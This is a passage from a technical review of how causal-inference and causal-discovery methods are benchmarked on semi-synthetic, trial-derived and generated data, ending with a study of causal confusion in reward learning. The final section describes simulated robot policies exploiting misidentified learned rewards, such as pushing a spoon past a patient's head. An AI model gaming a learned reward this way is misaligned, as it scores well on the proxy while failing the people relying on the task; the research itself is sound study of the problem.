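*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) examines whether a method chosen on simulated data also does well on real data. The study covers 117 benchmark instances, of which five are real and 112 are semi-synthetic: the 100 IHDP draws, 10 ACIC datasets, one dataset of twins and one simulated version of advertising data from the company Criteo. Panagopoulos ran 19 methods on most of the instances: five general strategies, each with three kinds of prediction model, and four specialised methods, including TARNet and causal forest.

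PEHE requires both potential outcomes, so nobody can compute it on real data, and practitioners use observable metrics instead. One example is Uplift@20, which is the average outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated among the 20% of people with the highest predicted effects. The Qini score makes a similar comparison at every percentage and measures the gain over choosing people at random. RATE is similar but gives more weight to the people with the highest predicted effects.

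The method with the best PEHE on the semi-synthetic data had average ranks of 13, 12.3 and 10.3 under Uplift@20, Qini and RATE. A method picked at random from the 19 would have an expected rank of 10. Taken at face value, these ranks mean that choosing by PEHE is no better than chance on these metrics, and perhaps worse.

However, these averages are based on very little data. They all describe one method, a neural network called DragonNet, and each averages its rank over only three benchmark families. In the detailed scores for Uplift@20, DragonNet ranks 6th on ACIC, 18th on IHDP and about 15th on the twins, where all 19 methods score between −0.05 and −0.01.

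The IHDP scores also contradict each other. DragonNet has the lowest PEHE, 0.65, and a policy value of 10.37, which is the average outcome if only the children with a positive predicted effect get visits. A wrong decision about a child lowers that child's outcome by at most the error in the predicted effect, so DragonNet's policy value should be within 0.65 of the best possible. Another method reached 17.14, so DragonNet should have at least 16.49. The three reported scores cannot all come from the same draws on the same scale. DragonNet's averages may leave out some extreme draws, which would lower both its PEHE and its policy value.

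The ACIC scores show no such contradiction. The method with the lowest PEHE there ranked 2nd under Uplift@20, joint 2nd under Qini and 5th under RATE, which is much better agreement than the headline figures suggest.

On average, observable ranking metrics agree with each other more than with metrics that use the simulated truth, which is some evidence against the objection that they are too noisy to judge anything. The objection arises because IHDP test sets contain only about 75 children, so the top 20% is 15 children, of whom about three had the treatment. Panagopoulos measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.355 between two observable ranking metrics and 0.256 between a ranking metric and a truth-based one. Ignoring ties, two ranking metrics put a pair of methods in the same order about 68% of the time, compared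 with 63% for a ranking metric and a truth-based one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶), but 100 of the 111 instances behind it are IHDP draws with the same children.

The metrics can also be biased, because they compare treated and untreated people without adjustment. Suppose the treatment adds 4 points for one group, in which treated and untreated people are otherwise alike. In a second group it adds 2 points, but the treated people would have scored 3 points higher than the untreated people even without it. The raw differences are 4 and 5, so a method that wrongly ranks the second group first gets the higher score. This can happen on IHDP, ACIC and any real dataset where treatment wasn't randomly assigned.

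Even a perfect ranking metric would measure something different from PEHE. A method that predicts twice the true effect for everyone has a large PEHE but ranks people perfectly. Someone deciding which 20% of people to treat needs the correct ranking, not the exact effects, and so does a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Judging the rankings against the simulated true effects would remove the noise and the confounding while still measuring ranking, but Panagopoulos's metrics do not include this comparison.

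Panagopoulos compared semi-synthetic and real data using observable metrics for both. The X-learner and DragonNet had the best average ranks on semi-synthetic data, while the doubly robust learner and the R-learner had the best on real data. But rankings also transfer poorly between real datasets. Under Uplift@20, an R-learner built on the tree method XGBoost ranked 2nd of 19 on a health survey and 16th on data from a retailer. Noise and differences between datasets therefore explain some of the mismatch between semi-synthetic and real rankings.

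The Criteo data allow the fairest test because the real and simulated versions have the same 14 million people and the same treatments, and only the outcomes differ. Panagopoulos ran six methods on both and found that the rankings partly transferred. Under Uplift@20, five of the six kept nearly the same order, with the three XGBoost methods ahead of two regression methods. The sixth, a single regression with treatment as an input, came last on the simulated outcomes and second on the real ones. The form of the outcome probably explains this. A linear regression of this kind predicts the same effect for everyone, so it cannot rank people. For the real yes-or-no purchases, Panagopoulos's procedure calls for logistic regression, which predicts a larger effect for people who were already more likely to buy. This crude rule works well on the real data, but the simulation removed it by changing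 the type of outcome.

### Sorting variables by variance

In the benchmarks above, the direction of cause and effect is known. Causal discovery methods try to infer from a table of measurements which variables influence which. Researchers usually test them on data simulated from a random graph whose arrows form no loops. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables with arrows into it, plus its own noise.

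Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that such data give away much of the answer. A variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Take a chain of three variables in which every weight is 1 and every noise term has a variance of 1:

X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂, X₃ = X₂ + N₃

The variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting by variance gives the causal order. Regressing each variable on all the earlier ones then gives X₂ a coefficient of 1 on X₁, and X₃ a coefficient of 1 on X₂ and 0 on X₁. X₁ therefore has no direct arrow to X₃, and the result is the true graph, X₁ → X₂ → X₃.

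If the noise is normally distributed, nothing else in the data reveals the direction. The reversed chain fits equally well, with a coefficient of 2/3 for X₂ on X₃ and 1/2 for X₁ on X₂. The sorting rule succeeds only because of the scale on which the simulation produced the variables. If somebody recorded X₁ in centimetres instead of metres, its variance would be 10,000, and the rule would put it last and reverse the first arrow.

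Reisach and colleagues call their measure of this pattern varsortability. It is the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, so 1 means that sorting by variance works perfectly and 0.5 is chance. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulated linear graphs. They drew weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, as is common, and an effect usually has more variance than its cause when the weight's absolute value exceeds 1. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57.

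Their sorting rule, sortnregress, is a shortcut baseline, a deliberately crude predictor that uses only the leaked cue. It matched the much more elaborate methods NOTEARS and GOLEM on the simulated data. NOTEARS picks the graph with the smallest total squared error, which depends on the variables' variances. For X₁ and X₂ alone, the correct arrow gives a total of 2 (the variance of X₁ plus the noise in X₂), while the reversed arrow gives 2.5. NOTEARS can therefore get the direction right from the scale of the variables alone.

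Standardising rescales every variable to a variance of 1, which removes this cue. Either direction of the arrow then leaves a total error of 1.5. In the experiments, sortnregress did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS did far worse than before.

Standardised data still carry some trace of the causal order. In the chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃, and rescaling changes neither. The correlations rise along the chain because each variable inherits more variation than the one before it, while the noise stays the same size. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing that the causal direction is the one in which correlations increase does better than chance on standardised chains.

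The effect of this leaked cue depends on the method. *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for data recorded over time, reports that variance sorting scored 0.93 on its raw linear data, against 0.99 for the specialised method DYNOTEARS. Standardising changed results by more than 0.05 on six of the nine kinds of data, with the largest drop, from 0.79 to 0.46, on seasonal data. Results for methods that ignore scale did not change. Such a cue can therefore raise scores and change which method ranks first.

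### Repairs and new shortcuts

A follow-up paper, *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023), turned the leftover pattern into a second sorting rule. It sorts variables by R², the share of each variable's variance that all the others explain, so the units do not matter. For the three-variable chain, the shares are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.67, and the rule gets two of the three directed paths right. According to *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025), no processing after the simulation can remove this pattern, so the simulation has to change.

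Several groups have therefore proposed new simulators. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable during generation, before it influences the next one. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) presents a different way of sampling the models, which gives lower R²-sortability than two existing simulators do.

*A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies a third shortcut that survives these repairs. It uses the graph's shape, which the new simulators don't change. The paper defines a variable's relatives as all the descendants of its ancestors, where every variable counts as its own ancestor and descendant. If X₁ and X₂ are independent causes of X₃, then X₁ and X₂ each have two relatives (themselves and X₃), and X₃ has three. The number of relatives never decreases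 from cause to effect, and anyone can estimate it by counting how many variables correlate with the one in question. Sorting variables by this number is useless in the three-variable chain, because every variable has three relatives. But in random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, which are common in the literature, it approximates the causal order very well.

Real graphs vary much more than the usual random ones. Sorting by relatives scores 0.50 on the protein graph and 0.96 on a model of a complete production line, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark that uses only those random graphs therefore covers a narrow part of this range.

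The same flaws can matter when simulated data train a model instead of testing it. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to estimate treatment effects entirely from synthetic datasets. They showed that these networks can learn a prior that favors little confounding, and that their estimates can then remain biased no matter how much real data they are given.

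A sorting pattern may not always be a flaw. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports low sortability by both variance and R² on a collection of real-world graphs. But *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* cites two real time series, one of river flows and one from a physical test device, that lie at opposite extremes of sortability. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue that researchers could explicitly assume sortability where the application supports it, as they already assume linear effects or particular kinds of noise.

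They also conjecture that builders can move such patterns around but not eliminate them. For example, rescaling during generation confines the weights to a smaller range, where some real causal links barely affect the correlations. This disadvantages methods that rely on detecting those effects.

Their experiments include a reversal much like the one on IHDP. DirectLiNGAM uses non-normal noise to find the direction of every arrow, while FLOP uses only correlations and guesses any direction they leave open. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP did better even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, because the correlations determined most directions in these graphs. On chains, where correlations determine none of the directions, DirectLiNGAM did better.

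Kugler and colleagues therefore want benchmark builders to change one condition at a time and report where each method fails. In their tests, FLOP did worse on denser graphs and DirectLiNGAM did worse as the noise approached a normal distribution, while variance sorting improved as the weights grew.

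## Confounded data made from randomised trials and fitted generators

The treatment-effect benchmarks in the previous section use simulated outcomes, and the formula behind those outcomes can determine which method performs best. A builder can avoid making up a formula in two ways. One is to discard some participants from a randomised trial, which adds confounding but keeps the outcomes real. The other is to fit a generative model to a real dataset and use it to generate the unobserved outcomes.

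### Discarding people from a trial

A large trial gives a good estimate of the average effect (the mean outcome of the treated people minus that of the untreated). *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2021) describes how to make confounded data from the same trial and use that estimate as the known answer. The builder picks a covariate (a characteristic recorded before treatment) associated with the outcome, and a function that sets the probability of treatment for each value of the covariate. For each person, a computer then draws "treated" or "untreated" using that probability. The builder keeps the people whose real treatment matches the draw, along with their real outcomes, and discards everyone else.

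If f is 0.8 for older patients and 0.2 for younger ones, most of the remaining treated patients are older and most of the untreated are younger. Age is now a confounder, so a method that ignores it gets the wrong answer. Hill did something similar for IHDP when she removed some children from the treated group, but she then simulated the outcomes.

The builder controls how strongly the covariate affects treatment but not how strongly it affects the outcome. If age barely matters to recovery, there is little confounding however extreme f is. The trial also records only one outcome per person, so it can't show whether a method gets individual effects right. The procedure typically throws away about half the data, although Gentzel and colleagues show how to reweight the discarded people and use them as a test set.

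A developer could treat preference data the same way. In the earlier example about medical expertise, a developer who had assigned questions to users at random could discard comparisons until experts again judged most of the niche questions. Every choice would come from a real person, and the full trial would give the correct figure, 55%.

### How discarding can change the answer

Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, found a flaw in this procedure. The following example, with invented numbers, shows the flaw. In a trial of 2,000 people, half have a characteristic (C = 1) and half don't (C = 0), and 30% of each half got the treatment. The treatment adds 2 to the outcome of people with C = 1 and has no effect on people with C = 0, so the true average effect is 1. The builder wants the probability of treatment to be 0.8 when C =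 1 and 0.2 when C = 0.

| Group | People in the trial | Left by the 2021 procedure | Left by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, treated | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| C = 1, untreated | 700 | 140 | 75 |
| C = 0, treated | 300 | 60 | 75 |
| C = 0, untreated | 700 | 560 | 300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Share with C = 1 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Effect after correct adjustment | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |

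The 2021 procedure mostly keeps untreated people when C = 0 and treated people when C = 1. This trial has more untreated people than treated people, so more of the C = 0 group is kept. People with C = 1 make up 38% of the resulting dataset, and a method that adjusts for C perfectly would estimate an average effect of 2 × 0.38 = 0.76. That is the correct average for the remaining people, but the benchmark would compare it with 1.

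A worse method can therefore get a better score. Suppose everyone's outcome without treatment is 0. The unadjusted difference between treated and untreated people is then 1.6, because 80% of the remaining treated people have C = 1. A method that removed only about 70% of the gap between 1.6 and 0.76 would estimate the effect as 1 and get a perfect score.

Keith and colleagues' proof starts from the formula for the average effect, which multiplies the effect in each covariate group by that group's share of the population and sums the results. Discarding people on the basis of treatment and covariates doesn't change the average outcome for any combination of the two, so the effect within each group stays the same. The groups' shares do change, and the remaining data don't show what they were originally. The same 1,000 people in the example could have come from a trial in which half the people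 were treated, 38% had C = 1, and the target probabilities were about 0.63 and 0.10. The true average effect in that trial is 0.76. It is impossible to tell from the data alone which trial they came from, so the average effect is not identifiable.

The procedure doesn't change the mix of people when exactly half of those in the trial got the treatment, because everyone then has a probability of 0.5f + 0.5(1 − f) = 0.5 of staying, whatever f is. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the average effect stays the same even when the mix changes. Gentzel and colleagues proved their main theorem for trials with a half-and-half split, and wrote that an unequal split only amounts to using a different f. In the example, the unequal split does shift the treatment probabilities in that way, but it also changes the share of people with C = 1.

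### Rejection sampling

Keith and colleagues fix the problem by keeping each person with probability

P*(T | C) / (M · P(T)).

Here T is the treatment the person received, P*(T | C) is the target probability of that treatment given the person's covariates, and P(T) is the share of people in the trial who received it. M is the largest value of P*(T | C) / P(T) for anyone, and dividing by it keeps the result from exceeding 1. In the example, M is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. Treated people with C = 1 always stay, and untreated people with C = 1 stay with a probability of 0.2 / (2.67 × 0.7), or about 0.11.

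Dividing by P(T) compensates for one treatment being more common than the other. Within each covariate group, the share of people who stay is the sum over both treatments of P(T) × P*(T | C) / (M · P(T)). The P(T) terms cancel and the target probabilities add up to 1, so the share is 1/M in every group. Every group therefore shrinks by the same factor, to 37.5% of its original size in the example, and correct adjustment recovers the true effect of 1. The drawback is a smaller dataset, which shrinks further as the builder makes the confounding stronger.

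In simulations where the estimator had the correct covariates and the correct formula, the older procedure had an average error of 0.222 when 30% of people were treated, compared with 0.009 for rejection sampling. When half were treated, the errors were 0.009 and 0.007, respectively. In a harder setting with five covariates, the older procedure's error was 0.252, nearly as large in size as the true effect of −0.26, and none of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 1,000 runs.

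Keith and colleagues also tried rejection sampling on a real trial with about 70,000 observations from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The site had randomly varied which of two buttons came first on a paper's page, and putting the "enhanced reader" button first raised clicks on it by 11.3 percentage points. They took the 4,379 observations for physics and medicine papers, where readers click at different rates, and discarded some so that the order of the buttons depended on the field. They gave the estimation methods only the words of each title and abstract. The confounder, field, had to be inferred from this text, though a classifier could predict it almost perfectly.

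Ignoring the text gave an average error of 21% of the true effect. Adjusting for the actual field still left an error of 12%, because the samples were small. This narrow range makes it hard to tell good methods apart, but the test did reveal some bad ones. Double machine learning was off by 13% with boosted decision trees and by 191% with logistic regression, which is much worse than ignoring the text.

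### How many choices the builder has left

Keith and colleagues argue for using trials mainly because they limit researcher degrees of freedom, the choices in designing a study that may tilt the result towards the one the researchers want, whether they intend it or not. Someone who simulates outcomes chooses the formula, the noise and the size of the effect, whereas someone who uses rejection sampling chooses only the function P*(T | C).

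In practice the builder chooses more than that. Keith and colleagues looked for pairs of fields that differed strongly in click rates. They also tried several pairs of target probabilities and kept 0.85 and 0.15, for which the added confounding most often exceeded the error left after correct adjustment. These choices are sensible and the paper reports them openly, but someone promoting a new method could make similar choices to suit the method's strengths. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, raises this worry about benchmarks that simulate treatments and outcomes from a document's metadata. It recommends blind competitions like the one in 2016.

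Using trial data can also change the conclusions. Gentzel and colleagues ran seven methods on 37 datasets. The methods did about equally well on data from trials, simulators, and computer systems where every treatment can be tried on every unit. The methods differed far more on datasets with simulated outcomes, including five from the 2016 competition. Gentzel and colleagues suspect that the simulated formulas are more complicated than anything in nature. Their own confounding may have been too simple, since it ran through a single covariate, but adding a second made little difference.

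The methods may instead have scored similarly because the trial data posed an easy problem. Gentzel and colleagues could not control how strongly their covariates affected the outcomes, and all methods perform well when there is little bias to remove. The organisers of the 2016 competition, by contrast, deliberately made many of their datasets difficult. The similar scores on trial data therefore don't establish that the methods would also perform similarly where confounding is severe.

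### Generators fitted to real data

Most real datasets do not come from a trial. *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) fits neural networks to such data and uses them as a simulator. One network learns the probability of treatment given a person's covariates, and others learn the distribution of outcomes with and without treatment. To generate a record, the program takes a real person's covariates, draws a treatment and then draws an outcome. It can draw outcomes both with and without treatment, so the builder can calculate the true effect in the generated data.

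RealCause has three settings, which control overlap, how much the effect varies between people, and the size of the effect. The last setting divides every outcome by the average effect and multiplies it by the desired one, so asking for an effect of zero would make every outcome zero. *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference* (2024), which proposes a rival generator, notes that RealCause cannot realistically model an average effect of zero. This would be a serious limitation in reward learning, because a nuisance feature by definition has zero effect on the true reward.

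Credence, a generator presented in *Validating Causal Inference Methods* (2022), sets the size of the treatment effect during training. The user specifies the effect, which can be zero, and an amount of hidden confounding, and the training loss penalises departures from both. Changing either value means retraining the generator, and *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference* reports that retraining significantly changed how the covariates depended on each other. Someone who compared methods at two effect sizes would therefore also be comparing them on two different populations.

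Neal and colleagues call the generated data statistically indistinguishable from the real data, based on tests that look for differences between two samples. RealCause passed all of these tests on IHDP, but a plain linear model also passed every test they applied to it there, which suggests that the tests could not detect much in such a small dataset. The tests also cover only the outcomes in the dataset, whereas a treatment effect depends equally on the missing ones.

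IHDP's outcomes are simulated, so each child's outcome under the treatment they did not receive is known and can be used to check RealCause. The average effect in the data RealCause generated was 4.19, against a true value of 4.02. For individual children's effects, the root mean squared error was 51.5, almost thirteen times the true average effect. Neal and colleagues attribute this to the small training sample of 374 children.

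### What the error of 0.17 left out

The figure of 0.17 came from one training run on one of the many versions, or draws, of the IHDP outcomes. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reproduced it and then varied the training seed and the draw separately. Training with 20 random seeds on the same draw gave a mean error of 0.38 and a maximum of 1.77. With one seed and 100 draws, the mean was 0.95 and the maximum was 9.45.

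The draws have very different scales, as the previous section described, so some of this increase is expected. Poinsot and colleagues do not adjust for this, but their appendix lists each draw's true average effect and its error averaged over 20 seeds, which allows a rough check. Since the average effect on the treated children is always 4, the average over all children can be far from 4 only in draws where the effect varies a lot between children.

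In 72 of the 100 draws, the true average is between 3.5 and 4.5 and the mean error is about 0.49. The other 28 have a mean error of about 1.85, which accounts for nearly 60% of the total error and raises the overall mean to 0.87. The figure of 0.95 is for a single seed. In the most extreme draw, large positive and negative effects cancel, so the true average is −0.6 even though the average effect on the treated children is still 4. The mean error of 6.2 in that draw therefore looks ten times as large as the effect.

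Roughly half of the increase from 0.17 to 0.95 comes from draws with unusual scales. Even in the 72 ordinary draws, the typical error is about 12% of the effect and almost three times the published figure, partly because the published run had a low error by chance.

The known answer is still correct despite these errors, because a benchmark built with RealCause compares each method's estimate with the effect in the generated data, which the builder can calculate whether or not it matches the effect in the original dataset. But the errors undermine the claim that the generated data resemble the original in the respect that matters most for testing causal methods. Poinsot and colleagues add that rankings of methods based on RealCause are unstable. This is plausible, but the results they present are errors in the average effect, not rankings.

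They also checked whether realism tests could filter out bad training runs. For each draw, they compared the errors of all 20 runs with those of the runs that passed. The difference was statistically significant in only one draw out of 100, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. The tests were weak because they compared the distributions of treatments and outcomes separately, ignoring how outcomes depend on treatment, so a generator could pass both and still get the treatment effect wrong.

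### Text written from known variables

So far, the simulated part of the data has been a number. A preference benchmark needs text. The closest precedents come from research on medical notes, where a confounder may appear only in what a doctor wrote.

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, use the question of whether vitamin D deficiency causes a complication of pregnancy. The patient's socioeconomic status affects both and influences the wording of the notes, but it isn't in the structured records. They set the true effect at +0.1 and chose the other probabilities so that an analyst who ignored socioeconomic status would find −0.1.

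The method makes the text depend on the hidden variable by ranking the vocabulary once for each of the variable's two values. One setting controls how much the two rankings differ, and another controls how strongly the generator favours the top-ranked words. The method was applied to a toy vocabulary of 16 words, a topic model that ignores word order, and a small version of the language model GPT-2. Favouring the top words too strongly makes GPT-2's text incoherent. With "her", "magic" and "ability" as the favoured words, a sentence about what a child was known for becomes "her ability one ability her magic ability her magic".

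Wood-Doughty and colleagues judge whether a setting is realistic by training a simple classifier to guess the hidden variable from the text. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, the signal is stronger than in real notes, and if it does no better than chance, there is no signal for a method to find. Builders of preference data could check a planted feature the same way, by comparing how well a simple classifier detects it with how well one detects similar features in real answers.

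All four methods removed nearly all the bias on the 16-word vocabulary when the signal was strong. On the GPT-2 text, three of them removed about half of it at best. The fourth, which guesses the hidden variable and then corrects for errors in its guesses, came within 0.01 of the truth. But it needed examples labelled with the hidden variable, which a hospital might not be able to provide. The other methods did not have these labels, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in information.

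The type of text also affected how well a common shortcut worked, which is to choose models by their predictive accuracy. More accurate text classifiers tended to have better effect estimates on the toy vocabulary, but on GPT-2 text this correlation disappeared for the two methods that use the text to predict who gets the treatment. Neal and colleagues had found that better predictions usually correlated with better effect estimates when they compared versions of the same kind of model, but every confounder in their data was a recorded number.

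SynSUM, a later dataset of 10,000 fictional patients with respiratory complaints, has much more natural text. *From Text to Treatment Effects* (Arno, Rabaey and Demeester, 2024) describes how it was made. A medical expert specified a network of probabilities linking illnesses, symptoms, antibiotics and days spent at home. A program drew each patient's record from this network, and GPT-4o then wrote a clinical note about the symptoms and any underlying conditions. The prompt left out the diagnosis, treatment and outcome, so the note could not reveal them directly. The five symptoms are the confounders because they affect both the prescription and the time at home.

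Arno and colleagues compared estimators given the symptoms, those given only a pretrained language model's numerical summary of the note, and those given neither. With 3,000 training records, the results using summaries fell between those of the other two. They suspect that the summaries contain the symptoms but spread them over many dimensions, which makes them hard to use. They did not test this, and the same result could arise if the summaries had lost some of the information.

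Generated text plays a different role in these datasets than in preference data. In SynSUM, the outcome depends on the symptoms in the record, so if GPT-4o omits a cough from the note, the note is less complete but the true effect of antibiotics stays the same. In a preference benchmark, the text itself is judged. If a builder asks a language model for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and labels the pair according to those instructions, a mistake in the "correct" answer makes the label wrong. Asking for a longer answer might also add useful content, in which case length is no longer purely a nuisance variable. A builder who generates text from known variables therefore has to check that the text has the intended properties and no others.

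### Are synthetic experiments worth doing?

Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, surveyed 111 computer-science papers on causal modelling. Of the 91 that included an evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, and only six compared predicted effects of interventions with effects measured in a real system. They object that researchers tend to generate synthetic data that satisfy their own method's assumptions, and can include only influences they already know about. They add that researchers have many choices in how to generate the data, and each group does it differently, so results are hard to compare.

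They backed this up with an experiment on computer systems, including the Postgres database. The same query can run under different settings, so both potential outcomes are observable. They fitted a causal model to the real measurements, generated synthetic data from it, and tested three algorithms on both datasets. The algorithms ranked in the same order on real and synthetic network data, but not on Postgres, where the order also depended on which algorithm had produced the generator. Three systems and three algorithms are a small sample, but this was a favourable case for synthetic data, since the generator was fitted to the same system used for the real test.

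Poinsot and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that synthetic experiments are still necessary, because only a simulation contains every potential outcome and lets a researcher change one condition while holding the others fixed. They think the problem is how researchers design and report the experiments. Researchers should describe the set of causal models they sampled from, the questions they asked, the training data, the algorithm that generated the examples, and how often each kind of example came up. People often leave out these frequencies, although they can determine which method has the best average, as the mix of settings in the 2016 competition showed.

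They also recommend starting with a simple case and adding one complication at a time, testing methods where their assumptions fail, and developing shared benchmarking platforms. They warn that a shared benchmark can encourage methods that exploit its quirks.

Poinsot and colleagues' best example of what a simulation can do concerns CausalNF, a method that predicts what would have happened to a particular case under a different treatment. CausalNF assumes that the causal formulas are smooth and reversible. When the researchers broke this assumption by distorting the noise, the error hardly rose and often fell. They then built two causal models that produce identical observed data but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. CausalNF learned the same model each time, so its error was 0.16 on one and 0.58 on the other. In theory, no method can be right about both from the observed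 data alone, but a simulation was needed to find out which one CausalNF would predict better.

A builder could use that design for reward models. As explained earlier, comparisons look the same whether labellers liked a feature or somebody added it to the winning answers afterwards. Testing one trained reward model against both versions of the truth would show which version its scores match better.

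No trial, however large, can identify how a person's two potential outcomes are correlated, so questions that depend on this correlation require simulation. The full range of individual effects depends on it. To predict that range, *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on simulated people for whom both outcomes exist. The resulting estimates improved on those of earlier networks in most of the paper's tests, but nobody can check the inferred correlation on real data.

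The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gentzel and colleagues call synthetic data potentially "indispensable" but insufficient, and would treat most studies without real data as exploratory. Poinsot and colleagues agree that simulations leave out whatever nobody thought of. They mainly disagree about order, since Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to test a generator like RealCause on fully synthetic data before anyone relies on it. RealCause's history supports this order, because its errors came to light on IHDP, where the outcomes are simulated and the true effects are available. Neal and colleagues also fitted RealCause to real data on job training, where nobody can calculate the same error.

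## Reward learning in simulated robots and grid worlds

Tien and colleagues' 2022 study, published in 2023, was the first systematic study of causal confusion in reward learning. It used simulated robot tasks with programmed rewards. Their reward models nearly always picked the better of two recordings, but most of the robots trained on those models failed.

### Three robot tasks

The tasks include Reacher (described earlier), Feeding and Itch Scratching. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The true rewards for these two tasks penalise distance and large actions, as Reacher's does. Feeding adds terms for food that lands in the mouth or on the floor. Itch Scratching adds a term for scratching, which requires the tool to touch the target in a new place without pressing too hard.

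Tien and colleagues produced recordings of varying quality by training an expert policy on the true reward and then replacing some of its actions with random ones. The probability of a random action was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. For the largest dataset, they made 324 recordings and compared every pair, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 preferences. These are less varied than 52,326 independent preferences would be, because each recording appears in 323 pairs and all the recordings come from one expert with different amounts of noise.

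They trained a small neural network on the preferences, then trained a policy on the network's scores for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
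| True return of the two policies | −42.7 and −5.6 | −27.4 and 128.9 | −47.2 and 248.4 |
| Learned return of the two policies | 45.0 and 3.4 | 277.2 and 124.0 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In the last two rows, the first number belongs to the policy trained on the learned reward.

### The three-part test for misidentification

Tien and colleagues require three results before they call a reward misidentified, because a low success rate alone does not prove that the reward model is wrong.

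The reward model must have a low error on test pairs, here 1,770 pairs from 60 separate recordings. This rules out ordinary training failures, such as overfitting or a network that is too small. The policy trained on the learned reward must also have a poor true return, which excludes reward errors that never affect what a policy does. Finally, the learned reward must give this policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward. If policy training had just got stuck, the policy trained on the true reward would have the higher score.

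The third requirement changed the conclusion about HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward gave the good policy 816 points and the bad one 191, so the problem was in policy training. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah is easy for a reward model because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

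Passing all three parts shows that the reward is wrong in a way that matters, but not whether the model relied on a nuisance feature or misused a relevant one. In the Feeding task, the model misused a relevant feature.

### A distance with the wrong sign

Let d be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows. Nearly all the recordings show the spoon in front of the face, where d equals −|d|. A reward model can therefore use d instead of −|d| and still rank the recordings correctly.

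Both versions give −30 at 30 cm in front of the mouth and 0 at the mouth. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the true version gives −20 and the learned one +20. Policy training raises the learned score, so it moves the spoon towards the mouth and then past the head. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how the learned reward responds to small changes in d. It increased with d almost everywhere, whereas a correct reward would decrease with d behind the mouth.

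The distance is part of the true reward, so no list of nuisance features would include it. The problem is a lack of overlap, and held-out recordings from the same noisy expert also lack it. Success on Feeding rose with more data, from 6% with 780 preferences to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but on the other two tasks it never exceeded 10%.

### Distractors, label noise and hidden causes

Reacher's inputs include true nuisance features, the joях' angles and speeds, which are irrelevant once the model has the fingertip's distance from the target. In the recordings, high speed goes with slightly higher reward, so the model gives speed a small positive weight. This hardly affects its ranking of the recordings, but a policy can increase speed far beyond anything in them, and the trained robot folds its arm and spins. Removing all the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance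 fell almost linearly with the number left in. The same change did not help on Feeding, where the misused input was relevant.

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One flips 10% of labels at random, one gives less weight to earlier parts of a recording, one skips pairs in which both recordings are bad, and one chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Policies did much worse with noisy labels, although test accuracy stayed high. This is most surprising for the Bradley–Terry labeller, because its noise should do no harm given unlimited data with overlap. It also mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs in the runs where Tien and colleagues counted errors. However, comparing the same 324 recordings again cannot add behaviour that none of them contains.

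They used EPIC, a distance between reward functions over a chosen set of states, to compare each learned reward with the true one. On Feeding, the reward learned from Bradley–Terry labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels in the recorded states (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it in the states the policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). The differences are small and come from only three runs, though they are consistent with the policies' poor performance.

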